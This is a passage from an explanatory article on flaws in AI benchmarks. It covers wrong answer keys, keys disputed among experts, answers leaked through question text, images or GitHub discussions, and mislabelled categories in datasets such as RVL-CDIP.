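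Another question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The listed answer is oganesson, of which scientists have made only five atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, that some chemists doubt it is noble, and that published figures for the Earth's noble gases leave it out.

The evidence against some other keys is weaker. According to one key, adult snakeflies have been seen feeding on nectar. FutureHouse could not find a record of this, but it may have missed one.

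FutureHouse blames the way the benchmark was built. Question writers had to check that leading models got their questions wrong, but reviewers did not have to verify an answer's full rationale if this would take more than five minutes. This process favours questions with wrong keys, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. Suppose writers draft 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong keys, and the models can answer 80% of the other 950. Only 190 of the sound questions are kept, along with nearly all 50 of the faulty ones. The check alone raises the share of wrong keys from 5% to about 21%.

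The benchmark's makers responded by September 2025 with a revised paper and a new review of biology, chemistry and health questions. They reported an expert disagreement rate of about 18%, which rose to 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question, a rule they considered close to FutureHouse's method. They argued that this much disagreement is normal for difficult expert benchmarks, and that physicians often disagree about complex health questions.

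The choice of rule therefore seems to explain much of the gap between 18% and 29%, although the two reviews did not cover the same questions. Neither figure counts proven mistakes, but even the lower one means that experts dispute nearly one answer in five, which is a lot for a test whose instructions to reviewers called for an "objectively correct, univocal answer". FutureHouse has released a smaller set, HLE Bio/Chem Gold, with only the questions that its experts and AI tools validated.

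### How errors pass into other benchmarks

Researchers often build new benchmarks from old ones and usually copy the keys without checking them. Land and Bikel examined seven benchmarks with 20,986 items. They used the responses of 114 models to pick out suspicious items, then read the most suspicious ones. Four of the benchmarks test models that judge other models' responses. Each item in these four contains a prompt and two or more responses, and the key names the best one.

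The hawk question reached JudgeBench through MMLU-Pro. JudgeBench pairs a correct response with an incorrect one and tests whether a judge model can tell them apart. Here, one response gives 198.7 metres and the other gives 202.7. JudgeBench labels the first response correct because it matches MMLU-Pro's key. A judge model that works out the real answer, 209.1, must still choose between two wrong responses. Correcting MMLU-Pro's key would not fix the JudgeBench item, because neither response is right.

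A correct answer key can also become ambiguous when a question is reused with new options. An MMLU question asks for the most common way in which a virus kills a cell. The keyed answer is that the virus induces apoptosis, a process in which the cell destroys itself, and this was the only good answer among the original four. To make the test harder, MMLU-Pro added options that a language model wrote and that were meant to be wrong. One was that the virus makes the cell explode through rapid replication. This describes lysis, which is equally well cited as the most common mechanism, so the question now has two defensible answers. JudgeBench reused the question with the same flaw.

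Some items cannot be answered without the original textbook. One item asks which of four qualities is missing from a list of criteria for choosing opinion leaders to support a publicity campaign. Public relations books commonly list all four, so the answer key depends on a list that the question does not name. This item passed unchanged from MMLU to MMLU-Pro and then to JudgeBench.

Land and Bikel found that the most common source of error was mechanical labelling, in which a fixed rule produces the key and nobody decides which response is better. RM-Bench, another test for judges, checks whether they prefer accuracy to style. It starts with a good response and a copy into which a model has inserted factual errors, then rewrites both in several styles. In the hard version, the good response is very short and the flawed one is long and neatly formatted.

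The short version is sometimes useless. One prompt asks for a program that finds the elements two arrays have in common. The response marked as better only restates the task in one sentence, while the one marked as worse contains a working program. The statistical method flagged 32% of the hard chat items as probable errors, compared with less than 1% of the items in GSM-MC. RM-Bench creates several versions of each pair, so an error in the original pair appears several times.

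Automatic tests and judge models can produce bad keys too:

- A prompt asks for a JavaScript function that returns two counts, one of even and one of odd palindromes. The response marked as better returns only the second count, because it puts the two in round brackets instead of square ones. The automatic tests missed the bug.
- A prompt asks about business etiquette in Japan. The response marked as better says that women are expected to take the lead in meetings, which is the reverse of the usual norm. GPT-4 had given this response a higher score than a shorter, accurate one, and RewardBench used the scores to set the key.

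### Keys for data extraction

The answer key is more complicated when a model has to extract information from a document, such as a lease. The model fills in named fields, such as the tenant and the end date, and developers call the result a structured output. The key contains a value for every field, and any of these values can be wrong.

Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, found that many apparent model errors on public benchmarks of this kind were really errors in the keys. They describe examples from three datasets:

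- In a dataset of personal information, a message gives 18/01/1960 as the date of an examination. The key records it as a date of birth and leaves the date field empty.
- In a dataset of leases, a contract runs for five years from January 1, 2009, which means that it ends on December 31, 2013. The official registration certificate in the same document gives this date, but the key uses a conflicting date from the contract, December 31, 2014. For another lease, the key gives the end date as "five years".
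- In FIRE, a dataset of financial texts, the key for one sentence lists "assets" as a financial entity but omits "liabilities". In a similar sentence it omits "assets" as well. Louisiana is a geopolitical entity in one key, while Texas is a location in another.

Unlike the other examples, the FIRE examples have no single field that is clearly wrong. Their answer keys follow no consistent rule, so a model cannot predict which answer will be scored as correct.

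Goh and Mueller report that every public dataset they studied had substantial problems, but they do not give an error rate. They have an interest in this result because they work for Cleanlab, the company whose error-detection method the paper presents, and because they offer four datasets of their own as replacements. But readers can confirm many of the examples from the quoted text alone.

Small error rates matter more in these tests because a common measure, document accuracy, counts a document as correct only if every field matches. The personal information dataset has 56 fields. If 1% of the fields in its answer keys were wrong, and the errors were spread at random, about 43% of the documents would contain at least one error, and a perfect model would be marked wrong on all of them.

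Some answers can remain ambiguous even after careful correction. In Goh and Mueller's repaired version of this dataset, one message says that a seminar has moved "NE Northeast". The answer key for the direction is "Northeast", so a model that copies the full phrase is marked wrong on that field.

### When experts disagree

Experts sometimes disagree, as the Humanity's Last Exam team rightly says, and this affects audits as well as benchmarks. Gema and colleagues had three annotators check five MMLU subjects and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa for whether a question contained an error was 1.0 in formal logic and 0.95 in college chemistry, but only 0.67 in virology and 0.64 in human sexuality. The 57% error rate in virology is therefore less certain than it looks. The human sexuality questions include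 one about the probable sexuality of Alexander the Great, which historians cannot settle.

Reliable sources can conflict too. One MMLU question is about the extent to which people in Ethiopia in 2013 thought political parties were corrupt. Figures from the website Our World in Data support the answer key, but a survey by the campaign group Transparency International contradicts it.

Land and Bikel call an answer key wrong if another answer is objectively better, and subjective if both answers are acceptable. In one of their subjective items, from GSM8K, James hires a carriage for four hours and gets one hour free. The first paid hour costs $15, and "each hour after that is twice the cost". If each hour costs twice as much as the one before, he pays 15 + 30 + 60 = $105. If every later hour costs twice as much as the first, he pays 15 + 30 + 30 = $75. The key is $75, but most models chose $105.

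Disagreement cannot explain all the errors. The answer of 150 for Marin and Nancy's apples, for example, is wrong as a matter of arithmetic. Land and Bikel found 27 items on which every generative model they tested rejected the key, and inspected each by hand. They judged 22 of the keys to be wrong and only five to be subjective. These items are an extreme group, mostly from RM-Bench, so the proportions would differ elsewhere.

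A subjective key is a problem in a benchmark even if its writer had good reasons for it. A model that answers $105 to the carriage question loses a mark for a reasonable reading, and the lost mark is not evidence about its arithmetic. Land and Bikel point out that such items can be useful for training, where the noise averages out over many examples, but are poor test items because scoring assumes that every key is correct.

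Benchmark builders can screen out many contested questions before release. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, includes a question only if two independent experts reached the answer in the key. A question that divides specialists, such as the one about the ampoule, would be unlikely to pass this check.

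## Answers given away by the question

When the question, the options or an attachment gives the answer away, a model can get an item right without the ability the item tests. This raises scores, and weak models gain most because a strong model would often have answered correctly anyway.

### Degrees of leakage

Some leaks reveal the answer outright, while others only improve the odds of a guess. From strongest to weakest, they are:

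- The item states the answer. A parser may have copied the worked solution into the question, or the question may contain a line such as "The correct answer is 3."
- An attachment shows the answer. An X-ray may have the diagnosis printed in one corner, or its file may have a name like "pneumonia_04".
- Another item supplies the answer. If question 12 begins "Since the reaction in question 11 releases heat", it may answer question 11.
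- The form of the options hints at the answer. The correct option may be longer than the others, or the only one without a word like "always" or "never". Such a feature is a shortcut, because it predicts the key without the knowledge that the item should test.

The harness determines whether a leak reaches the model. A file name that contains the answer has no effect if the harness sends only the image, and question 12 cannot reveal the answer to question 11 if the model receives each question separately.

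Contamination requires different tests because it comes from a model's training, not from the item. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reports that OpenAI found its own GPT-5.2 and models from Anthropic and Google could recite some of the original solutions to SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks.

### The KMMLU audit

KMMLU has about 35,000 questions, which its builders crawled from a website where people post Korean exam papers. One ecology question asks for the length of part of a drainage channel on a hillside. The crawler also copied a note from the website saying that the question contains an error and is being fixed, that readers who know the options should send them in, and that the correct answer is 3. Even someone who knows the subject would struggle to answer without the options, but a model can get the item right by copying the answer from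 the note.

Hong and colleagues searched the whole test set for leaked answers and three other types of error:

| Error type | Example | Questions | Share of test |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Leaked answer | The note on the drainage question | 42 | 0.11% |
| Missing reference | A question about "A" and "B" without the text that defines them | 512 | 1.46% |
| Damaged notation | "x2017" in place of x²⁰¹⁷ | 846 | 2.42% |
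| Unclear wording | Stray spaces inside Korean words | 1,284 | 3.67% |
| **All four types** | | **2,684** | **7.66%** |

The researchers found leaked answers with rules that detected overlapping text, and used GPT-4o to label the other three types of error. They then compared models' scores on faulty and clean questions. Models did significantly better on questions with leaked answers than on clean ones. They scored lower on questions with the other three types of error, and for missing references this was true of every model.

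The leaks are so rare that they can add only about a tenth of a percentage point to a model's total score. The other errors affect more than sixty times as many questions, so the four types of error together almost certainly lower KMMLU scores. The comparison doesn't show exactly how large either effect is, because the faulty questions may be easier or harder than the clean ones for other reasons.

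The 7.66% figure is uncertain because Hong and colleagues do not report how often a person would agree with GPT-4o's labels. GPT-4o may have flagged some sound questions and missed some faulty ones. A flagged question may also still be answerable. For example, one asks for the remainder when "x2017-1" is divided by "x2-x", and for the value of that remainder at x = 2017. A capable model can guess that 2017 and 2 are exponents and work out the answer, 2016.

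The instructions to GPT-4o covered missing material, notation and grammar, but not whether the answer key was right. The KMMLU figure therefore excludes wrong keys and is not comparable with the 6.49% error rate that Gema and colleagues estimated for MMLU, which includes them. The count of 42 leaks may also be too low, since text-matching rules can miss an answer given in different words.

The audit also found that about 5.36% of the test questions duplicated others in the test, and 5.46% overlapped with KMMLU's training questions. Duplicates within the test mainly give some questions extra weight. The overlap with the training questions is more serious, because training a model on them also teaches it answers to the test.

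Hong and colleagues then built KMMLU-Redux, a smaller and cleaner version. They took the most recent paper from each of 100 technical qualification exams and removed every question that at least four of seven small models answered correctly, which cut the set by 38.6%. They meant this step to make the test harder, but it should also remove many questions with leaked answers, since even a small model can copy an answer from the question. It does not help remove questions with wrong answer keys, because small models tend to fail those. The team then reviewed the remaining questions by hand and removed duplicates and questions that appeared in a large web corpus, leaving 2,587 questions.

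Models score lower on KMMLU-Redux than on KMMLU, but KMMLU-Redux is deliberately harder, so the drop does not show how much the errors in KMMLU had raised or lowered scores. The models ranked in almost the same order on both tests, with a rank correlation of 0.995 (1 means an identical order).

### Hiding part of the item

Text searches can find a stated answer but not a subtle clue. A more general method is to remove the part of the item that a model should need, ask the model to answer, and compare its score with random guessing. If every question has four options, random guessing scores 25% on average. If the number of options varies, the expected score is the average of 1/*K* over all items, where *K* is the number of options in an item.

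*Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish benchmark of questions about images, uses two versions of this test. In the first, the model receives the usual prompt without the image, and a high score means that many questions can be answered without seeing it. In the second, the model receives the image and the answer options without the question, and a high score means that the options reveal too much about the answers.

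*SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), a benchmark about long recordings from wearable cameras, passed a test of this kind. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 23.8% on 1,017 questions when given only each question and its four options. Random guessing on that many questions would usually score between about 22% and 28%. The result is good evidence against obvious clues, although a stronger model might find subtler ones.

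In *MMGist* (2026), models that could not see the images still averaged 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a test of expert knowledge. The paper distinguishes items whose wording makes only one option plausible from items that can be answered with general knowledge. For example, a question might show a food web and ask which organism makes its own food, with the options fox, owl, grass and mouse. The wording doesn't give the answer away, but a model can choose grass without looking at the picture. Both kinds of item are poor tests of image reading. Rewriting the options may fix the first kind, but the food-web question needs to ask about something that only the diagram shows.

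*ASTERISM* (2026), a benchmark of questions that require several images, gives examples from older benchmarks. One question concerns two castle towers whose names alone point to the answer, stone. Another includes code that compares 200 with 333 and produces no output because 200 is smaller, so a model can infer that the answer is probably D without looking at any image.

Removing questions that text-only models can solve is meant to leave only questions that need their images, but it does not guarantee this. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) tested three models with and without the images on MMStar, which was filtered this way. On 303 of the 1,500 questions (20.2%), the models were exactly as accurate without the image. The image gave these models no measurable help on those questions, but not all 303 necessarily leak their answers, because accuracy can also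 be equal when models fail both times.

The same test can be run by withholding sound. *Boosting Omni-Modal Language Models* (2026) gave a model only the visual part of benchmarks that combine audio and images, and repeated each question several times. The model solved a substantial share of the questions in Daily-Omni and OmniBench, but a smaller share in Video-Holmes. The test could not be applied to AV-Odyssey because some of its answer options are sounds.

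The most detailed results come from medicine. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, examined 7,706 multiple-choice questions with images from six medical datasets. They gave 13 versions of open models different parts of each question. They also built MedQA-MM, a harder set of 1,000 questions, by removing or repairing questions with shortcuts and choosing difficult ones that depend on the image.

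| Material given to the model | Accuracy on six datasets | Accuracy on MedQA-MM |
|---|---:|---:|
| Image, question and options | 62.63% | 26.59% |
| Question and options | 53.96% | 5.21% |
| Image and options | 43.84% | 28.47% |
| Options only | 29.71% | 12.33% |

On the original datasets, removing the image lowered scores by less than nine points. A program trained to guess from only the answer options and some details about their form and source scored 57.78% on one dataset, where random guessing would score 20%.

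Questions in the new set are much harder to answer without the image, but a text-only score of 5.21% is far below the guessing rate. The selection therefore seems to favour questions whose text leads these models to a wrong answer. Selecting hard questions can also raise the share of faulty ones. The team sorted 70 wrong answers on MedQA-MM by main cause, and the largest group, with 29 cases, was problems with the item or data.

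The share of questions that seem answerable without their source also depends on who tries to answer them. Khudov (2026) built *OenoBench*, a wine test, from facts in published sources and checked whether its questions could be answered without those facts. In a sample reviewed by certified wine experts, a human solved about 12% of the questions without the source. A panel of three language models judged about 83% answerable, and its agreement with the human was no better than chance.

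Khudov concludes that the models overestimated how much of this was general knowledge. But the flags did identify questions that were easier for models, since every model tested scored about 33 percentage points higher on them. A high score with the source hidden may therefore reflect real knowledge of wine, contamination or a clue in the question, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

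### Predicting the answer from its wording

One way to rule out knowledge and memory is to use a program that has neither. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, did this for benchmarks in which a model has to tell correct answers from wrong ones. Their program never sees the question. It measures six features of each answer:

- the number of negation words, such as "not"
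- whether the answer begins with a negation
- the share of hedging words, which express uncertainty
- the number of words
- the average length of the words
- the share of words that are different from one another

The program combines these measurements into a score with logistic regression, a simple method that gives each measurement a weight. Namjoo and colleagues fitted the weights on four fifths of the data, tested them on the rest, and repeated this until every answer had been in the test portion. When answers came in pairs, they kept both in the same portion.

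They report the result as AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. AUC is the probability that the program gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the features are useless, and 1 means they separate the two groups perfectly. AUC is safer than accuracy when one group is much larger. If 90% of the answers in a dataset are correct, a program that calls every answer correct is 90% accurate, but its AUC is 0.5.

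The worst result was an AUC of 0.973 for HaluEval QA, which tests whether a model can recognise false answers written by a language model. The false answers averaged 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3, so a program could do very well by preferring short answers. Other researchers had already noticed this difference in length.

The fault then passed into HaluBench, which took 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples word for word from HaluEval QA and kept the original labels. On those examples, the program reached an AUC of 0.971 without reading the question or the passage that a model is supposed to check the answer against. On MedHallu, a medical test that also uses false answers written by a model, the AUC was 0.821. Length alone gave 0.710, so other features of the wording also distinguished the answers. Some older tests had almost no such pattern. The AUC was 0.525 for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no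 questions, and 0.509 for PIQA, which tests everyday physical knowledge.

The audit mainly examined TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Its current version has 790 pairs of answers, each with one true and one false. The six features gave an AUC of 0.715 and picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy. Negation was the strongest clue, and the AUC fell to 0.641 when the team left out the count of negation words.

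This clue arises partly because TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions. If people wrongly believe that cracking their knuckles causes arthritis, a truthful answer has to deny it. But a model that denied every surprising claim would also do well on the benchmark, without knowing which claims were true. The benchmark could avoid this by including more surprising claims that are true.

Namjoo and colleagues instead removed pairs. Their method deletes the pair that most strengthens the overall pattern, refits the program and repeats until the AUC falls to a chosen limit. It then restores any deleted pair that does not push the AUC back over the limit. This left 476 of the 790 pairs, with an AUC of 0.528. A low AUC rules out only clues that the six features can detect, so clues that depend on the question may remain. The lists of negation and hedging words also work only in English.

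### Images and captions that contain the answer

Text inside an image can give away the answer to a question. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to look for text in medical images, then checked whether it revealed the answer or strongly narrowed it down. They flagged 5,645 instances of visible text across 13,940 images, but only 65 cases, less than 1% of the questions examined, carried a high risk of giving away the answer.

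Such leaks have little effect on a total score, but they are difficult to repair. Wang and colleagues considered only 15 of the 65 cases directly repairable. Covering a label can hide the tissue underneath, and some clues are part of the image. For example, metal coils that a surgeon placed in a blood vessel may show on an X-ray and reveal an earlier treatment. The team screened 1,347 cases with possible clues from devices or treatment materials, confirmed nine as shortcuts and judged another 48 borderline. It preferred excluding confirmed cases to editing them.

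An arrow or a device in an image can leak the answer to one question and be a necessary part of another. An arrow is a leak if the question tests whether a model can find a fracture without help, but other questions ask what the arrow points to, or whether a tube is in the right place. An auditor therefore has to know what each item should test, and cannot simply delete every image with an arrow.

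The answer may also be in the text around an image. *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* (2026) studied systems that search documents to answer questions, including questions about figures. For 25 of 34 questions written from captions, the caption contained the answer, so a system could succeed without processing the figure. A second group of 35 questions was written to depend on the image itself, and none of them had its answer in the caption.

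The paper also found answers to figure questions in the main text of scientific articles that the system could search. Benchmark builders therefore have to check the whole document, not just the caption, even if they tell question writers to ask only about the image.

### Coding tasks that describe the fix

SWE-bench and its successors test whether an AI agent can fix bugs or add features in real software. The agent receives a problem description and the existing code, and hidden tests check its changes. The descriptions come from GitHub, a site where programmers store code and discuss problems, and those discussions often include the solution. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists several forms of this: the intended algorithm, a maintainer's comment that gives the decisive condition, or a link to the finished fix.

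*SWE-Bench+* (2024) found 18 tasks in SWE-Bench Lite and 37 in SWE-Bench Verified whose description or discussion contained the solution. Human reviewers had screened SWE-Bench Verified for unclear descriptions and unfair tests, but not for leaked solutions. Discounting all suspicious successes, including incorrect fixes that passed the tests, lowered the share of tasks solved by SWE-Agent with GPT-4 from 22.4% to 10.0% on Verified and from 18% to 9.33% on Lite.

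These lower figures count every success on a leaked task as a failure. They may therefore understate what the agent could do without leaks, because it might have solved some of those tasks from an ordinary bug report. Removing the solution from each description and running the agent again would give a better estimate.

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) rewrote descriptions in this way. They reviewed all 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a later benchmark with longer tasks. A language model compared each instruction with the hidden tests and the reference solution, and professional engineers then checked the suspected faults. Leakage was the main defect in 22 tasks, or 3%. The team repaired 18 and discarded four.

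One of the repaired tasks concerned the encrypted email program Tutanota. The original instruction told the agent to change the error handling around a particular decryption function, which gave away the location of the fix. The new version describes only how the program must behave when decryption fails, including which errors it should report, so the agent has to find the right place in the code.

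A necessary detail can easily look like a leak. Engineers rejected 26 claims of solution leakage, more than for any other type of defect. Their rule was that an instruction must state any behaviour the hidden tests check, but not how the reference solution achieves it. In 141 tasks, the main defect was instead that the tests required something the instruction never mentioned, which can make a correct solution fail.

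Removing a leak can create an unfair task. To guard against this, Dan and colleagues gave each edited instruction to a second engineer who had not seen the original task or the reference solution. They kept the edit only if that engineer's code passed the hidden tests.

The files supplied with a task can leak the solution even when the description does not, so an audit that reads only the instructions would miss the leak. The copies of software projects distributed with SWE-bench, and later with SWE-Bench Pro, came with a change history that included the future fix. Dan and colleagues removed this history from the task files.

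### Whether models use the clues

Even when a pattern predicts the correct answers, models may not exploit it. A model could answer every HaluEval question correctly without using the length of the answers. Showing that a clue affects scores requires changing the clue while keeping the rest of the question the same.

Wang and colleagues took 306 medical questions in which the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others. They used GPT-5.4 to edit the options to reduce this difference, while keeping the image, the question and the correct answer. For example, if the correct option is a detailed treatment plan and a wrong one is just "aspirin", an editor can add a dose and a schedule to the wrong option. The team tested 17 model versions 20 times on each original and edited question. Average accuracy was 6.58 percentage points lower on the edited questions.

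The team made similar edits to two other sets of 101 questions. Accuracy fell by 4.77 points after they removed clues from words about location, direction or range, and by 3.50 points after they removed conspicuous words such as "always" and "never" from wrong options.

The pattern of new mistakes supports the idea that option length had influenced the models. After the length edits, the models chose the edited wrong options 9.47 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.87 points less often. If the edits had only made the questions more confusing, the extra errors would probably have spread over all the wrong options.

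The edits may still have changed more than the clue. Lengthening a wrong option can add details that make it more believable, and removing "always" from a false claim may make it nearly true. Human reviewers judged 142 of 150 sampled edits medically valid, which reduces this concern but does not remove it. The drops in score are good evidence that wording affects scores on these questions, but they do not measure its effect exactly.

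Models also differ in how much they depend on a clue. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues removed arrows, circles and similar marks from 200 medical images. Some models had often mentioned the marks in their explanations but lost little accuracy without them, such as GPT-5.4-mini (3.55 points) and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (3.75 points). An explanation that mentions an arrow is therefore weak evidence that the model needed the arrow to answer.

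The evidence for TruthfulQA is more mixed. Namjoo and colleagues wrote 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the negation, hedging and greater length that usually mark the true one. They trained nine classifiers on TruthfulQA, each using text representations from a different language model. The classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B chose the true answer in only 26.7% of the new pairs, well below the 50% expected by chance. When trained on the 476 cleaned pairs instead, it reached 45.0%. Five of the nine classifiers improved significantly after the same change.

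This shows that a system trained on TruthfulQA can learn the clues instead of the facts, but not that a chatbot uses them when it takes the test without such training. Namjoo and colleagues also ranked 14 open models on the full and cleaned versions, and the rankings had a correlation of 0.915. For random subsets of the same size, the correlation averaged 0.961 but fell below 0.915 in 8% of cases, so removing the clues did not clearly change the order more than removing pairs at random. The clues may have helped all 14 models by a similar amount, or hardly helped any of them.

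## Questions filed under the wrong category

An item can have a sound question and a correct key but still carry the wrong category label. What happens then depends on how researchers use the label:

- In a classification test, the category is the answer the model has to give. A wrong label is therefore a wrong key.
- In a results table, the category groups items so that researchers can report separate scores for chemistry, hard questions or Arabic. A wrong label moves a mark from one group to another.
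- In a filter, the category decides which items enter a test, such as those that need no image. A wrong label lets in an item that doesn't belong or keeps out one that does.

### RVL-CDIP, where the category is the answer

RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 greyscale images of single pages. They come from about seven million documents made public through lawsuits against US tobacco companies. Most are scans of paper, dating from roughly the 1950s to 2006. A model is given a page, or text extracted from it, and classifies it as one of 16 document types.

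In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach suggest that staff at the library that hosted the archive probably assigned the labels. The benchmark's builders warned that the archive had "missing or erroneous tags", but published no definitions of the categories.

Larson and Leach had to define the categories before they could count errors. They read 1,000 pages from each category to see where borderline documents usually ended up. Cheques, for example, made up 8.8% of the budget pages they read and 3.8% of the invoice pages, so they assigned cheques to "budget". Over about two years, seven student volunteers compared all 400,000 pages with the definitions. The project lead rechecked every page that a student marked as wrong or doubtful, and a sample of the rest.

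About 42,000 pages had a wrong label:

| Category | Fits no category | Belongs in another | Fits several | All errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Letter | 15.32% | 15.51% | 0.42% | 31.26% |
| Budget | 4.93% | 8.48% | 3.94% | 17.35% |
| Invoice | 5.83% | 8.52% | 0.60% | 14.94% |
| Questionnaire | 7.38% | 5.98% | 1.09% | 14.44% |
| Form | 4.54% | 3.60% | 6.10% | 14.25% |
| Handwritten | 9.50% | 2.12% | 1.03% | 12.66% |
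| Scientific report | 2.90% | 4.09% | 5.17% | 12.16% |
| Email | 8.12% | 1.27% | 0.12% | 9.51% |
| News article | 3.51% | 4.50% | 0.54% | 8.55% |
| Advertisement | 5.89% | 0.60% | 1.62% | 8.12% |
| Memo | 3.11% | 1.72% | 1.12% | 5.96% |
| Presentation | 3.26% | 1.34% | 0.87% | 5.47% |
| Scientific publication | 2.15% | 2.39% | 0.00% | 4.54% |
| File folder | 3.33% | 0.16% | 0.52% | 4.01% |
| Specification | 1.55% | 1.13% | 0.74% | 3.42% |
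| Resume | 1.47% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 1.48% |
| **All pages** | **5.17%** | **3.84%** | **1.49%** | **10.51%** |

A further 0.98% of pages remained doubtful after review.

Another team might draw some category boundaries differently, especially between letters and memos. Of the 3,878 letters that the reviewers moved to another category, they moved 3,253 to "memo". But even if those 3,253 counted as letters, about 18% of the letter labels would still be wrong, more than in any other category.

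### How the wrong labels changed accuracy

Larson and Leach scored models on the 40,000 test pages, first with the original labels and then without the 4,719 pages whose labels were wrong or doubtful. They scored models a third time after correcting 1,166 of those labels and removing the other 3,553 pages. They also retrained some models on corrected labels.

| Model | Original labels | Bad labels removed | Labels corrected | Corrected and retrained |
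|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Donut | 95.2% | 97.6% | 94.9% | – |
| LayoutLMv3 | 94.8% | 97.2% | 94.6% | 97.5% |
| Simple word-based classifier | 88.9% | 93.0% | 91.2% | 93.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.6% | 73.5% | 72.8% | – |

The first three models were trained on RVL-CDIP, but Llama 4 Maverick, a general language model, was not. It received the extracted text and a list of category names, and its scores cover only pages with text.

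Removing the mislabelled pages raised every model's accuracy, although some of the gain may come from losing pages that are hard to classify under any labels. Correcting the labels instead slightly lowered the scores of Donut and LayoutLMv3, the two most accurate models under the original labels. These models had learned the mistakes in the training data. On the 1,166 relabelled pages, LayoutLMv3 predicted the old, wrong category 75.8% of the time and the right one 15.7% of the time.

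The best published accuracy on RVL-CDIP is 98.8%, or 480 mistakes on the test set. A model with that score must have matched the recorded label on at least 3,837 (89%) of the 4,317 test pages with label errors. Many of those pages fit no category, so a model could not get their labels by recognising the type of document.

Identification numbers on the pages help explain how a model can match such labels. The parties stamped these numbers on nearly every page during the lawsuits, and pages with neighbouring numbers tend to have the same label. A program that used only the numbers chose the recorded category 69% of the time. When Larson and Leach erased them, image models trained on the original labels lost 11.6 to 18.3 percentage points on the 3,553 pages without a usable label, but 2.2 to 3.6 points on the others.

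Wrong training labels also made models worse at the real task. On 1,002 documents from other sources, most of them newer, LayoutLMv3's accuracy rose from 83.7% to 97.2% when it trained on corrected labels. Almost all of this gain came from handwritten pages.

### Strays in a subject score

Most benchmarks use category labels to report results, not as answers. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items labelled as chemistry, but 10 of them are really biology. A model answers 60% of the 90 chemistry items correctly and 90% of the 10 strays. That makes 54 + 9 = 63 correct answers, so the reported chemistry score is 63% instead of 60%. The size of the error is:

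change in subject score = (share of strays) × (score on strays − score on true items)

In this example, the misfiled questions change the category's score by 0.1 × (90 − 60) = 3 percentage points. If the model did equally well on the misfiled and correctly filed questions, the misfiling would not affect the score.

Wrong category labels don't change the score pooled over all items, because every item still counts once, but they can change the unweighted mean of the subject scores. Suppose the only other subject is biology, with 50 correctly labelled items, of which the model gets 45 right. With the wrong labels, the subject scores are 63% and 90%, and their mean is 76.5%. Moving the misfiled items back to biology gives scores of 60% and 90%, with a mean of 75%. The pooled score is 108 out of 150, or 72%, in both cases.

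### How often subject labels are wrong

Evidence on the accuracy of subject labels in language model benchmarks is limited. Most figures come from benchmark builders checking their own labels, and many measure how often a model and a person agree, not how often the labels are wrong.

*PhysElite* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad physics problems, reports the lowest rate of wrong subject labels. Its builders relabelled 800 randomly chosen problems and found five errors, or 0.6%. Labelling was fairly easy because there were only five broad subjects and some of the sources had chapter headings to copy.

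Labels assigned by language models are less reliable. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) tested a model that sorts items from many benchmarks into common categories. In a check of 307 items across all types of label, its subject labels were right 87.1% of the time. *What Does Neuro Mean to Cardio?* (2025) used GPT-3.5 to assign medical questions to one of 55 specialties, and about 75% of the labels were right with a single prompt.

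Some disagreements over a question's category arise because the categories overlap. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) compared existing manual category labels for 3,044 exam questions with labels from GPT-5.2, and the two sets matched on 85.1% of questions. The paper found no clear mistakes in the manual labels. One cause of disagreement was law, which MMLU files under humanities but could also count as a social science. The paper recommends comparing broad categories, because results for single subjects were too noisy to interpret.

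Labels can also be missing. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) lists the subjects of 6,150 test questions in MedMCQA, a benchmark built from Indian medical entrance exams. "Unknown" is the second largest subject, with 682 questions (11.1%).

Even a correct subject label may group questions that need different skills. *JE-IRT* (2025) clustered MMLU questions by how language models answered them, then compared the clusters with the 57 subjects. Agreement was only about 0.25 to 0.42 on measures where 1 is a perfect match. This limits what a subject score can show about a model's abilities, even if the labels are correct.

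### Difficulty labels

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) notes that difficulty labels in benchmarks such as GPQA mainly reflect how hard people find the questions. A label that is accurate for people can therefore misstate how hard a question is for a model.

*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested 12 models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation, which annotators had labelled easy, medium or hard by the number of reasoning steps. Accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of the models. In *AraLingBench* (2025), a test of Arabic grammar and usage, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 73.1% on hard questions and 50.0% on medium ones. Neither result proves that any particular label is wrong, but a low score on "hard" questions may not be due to their difficulty.

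Revising the labels can change how difficult a benchmark appears. After an audit of his wine test, Khudov gave 1,259 questions new difficulty labels, which raised the number in the top two of four levels from 509 to 1,679. Language models had flagged all but seven of the questions he relabelled, so most of the new labels, like the old ones, depend on automatic judgements.

Grouping questions by how well models answer them avoids relying on human judgments of difficulty, which may not match what models find hard, but it can label broken questions as hard. *FinExam-10K* (2026), a benchmark of finance exam questions, sorted items into three difficulty bands this way. Its builders then checked 30 items from each band for missing tables, figures or case descriptions and found 23 incomplete items, 17 of them in the hard band.

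### Language labels

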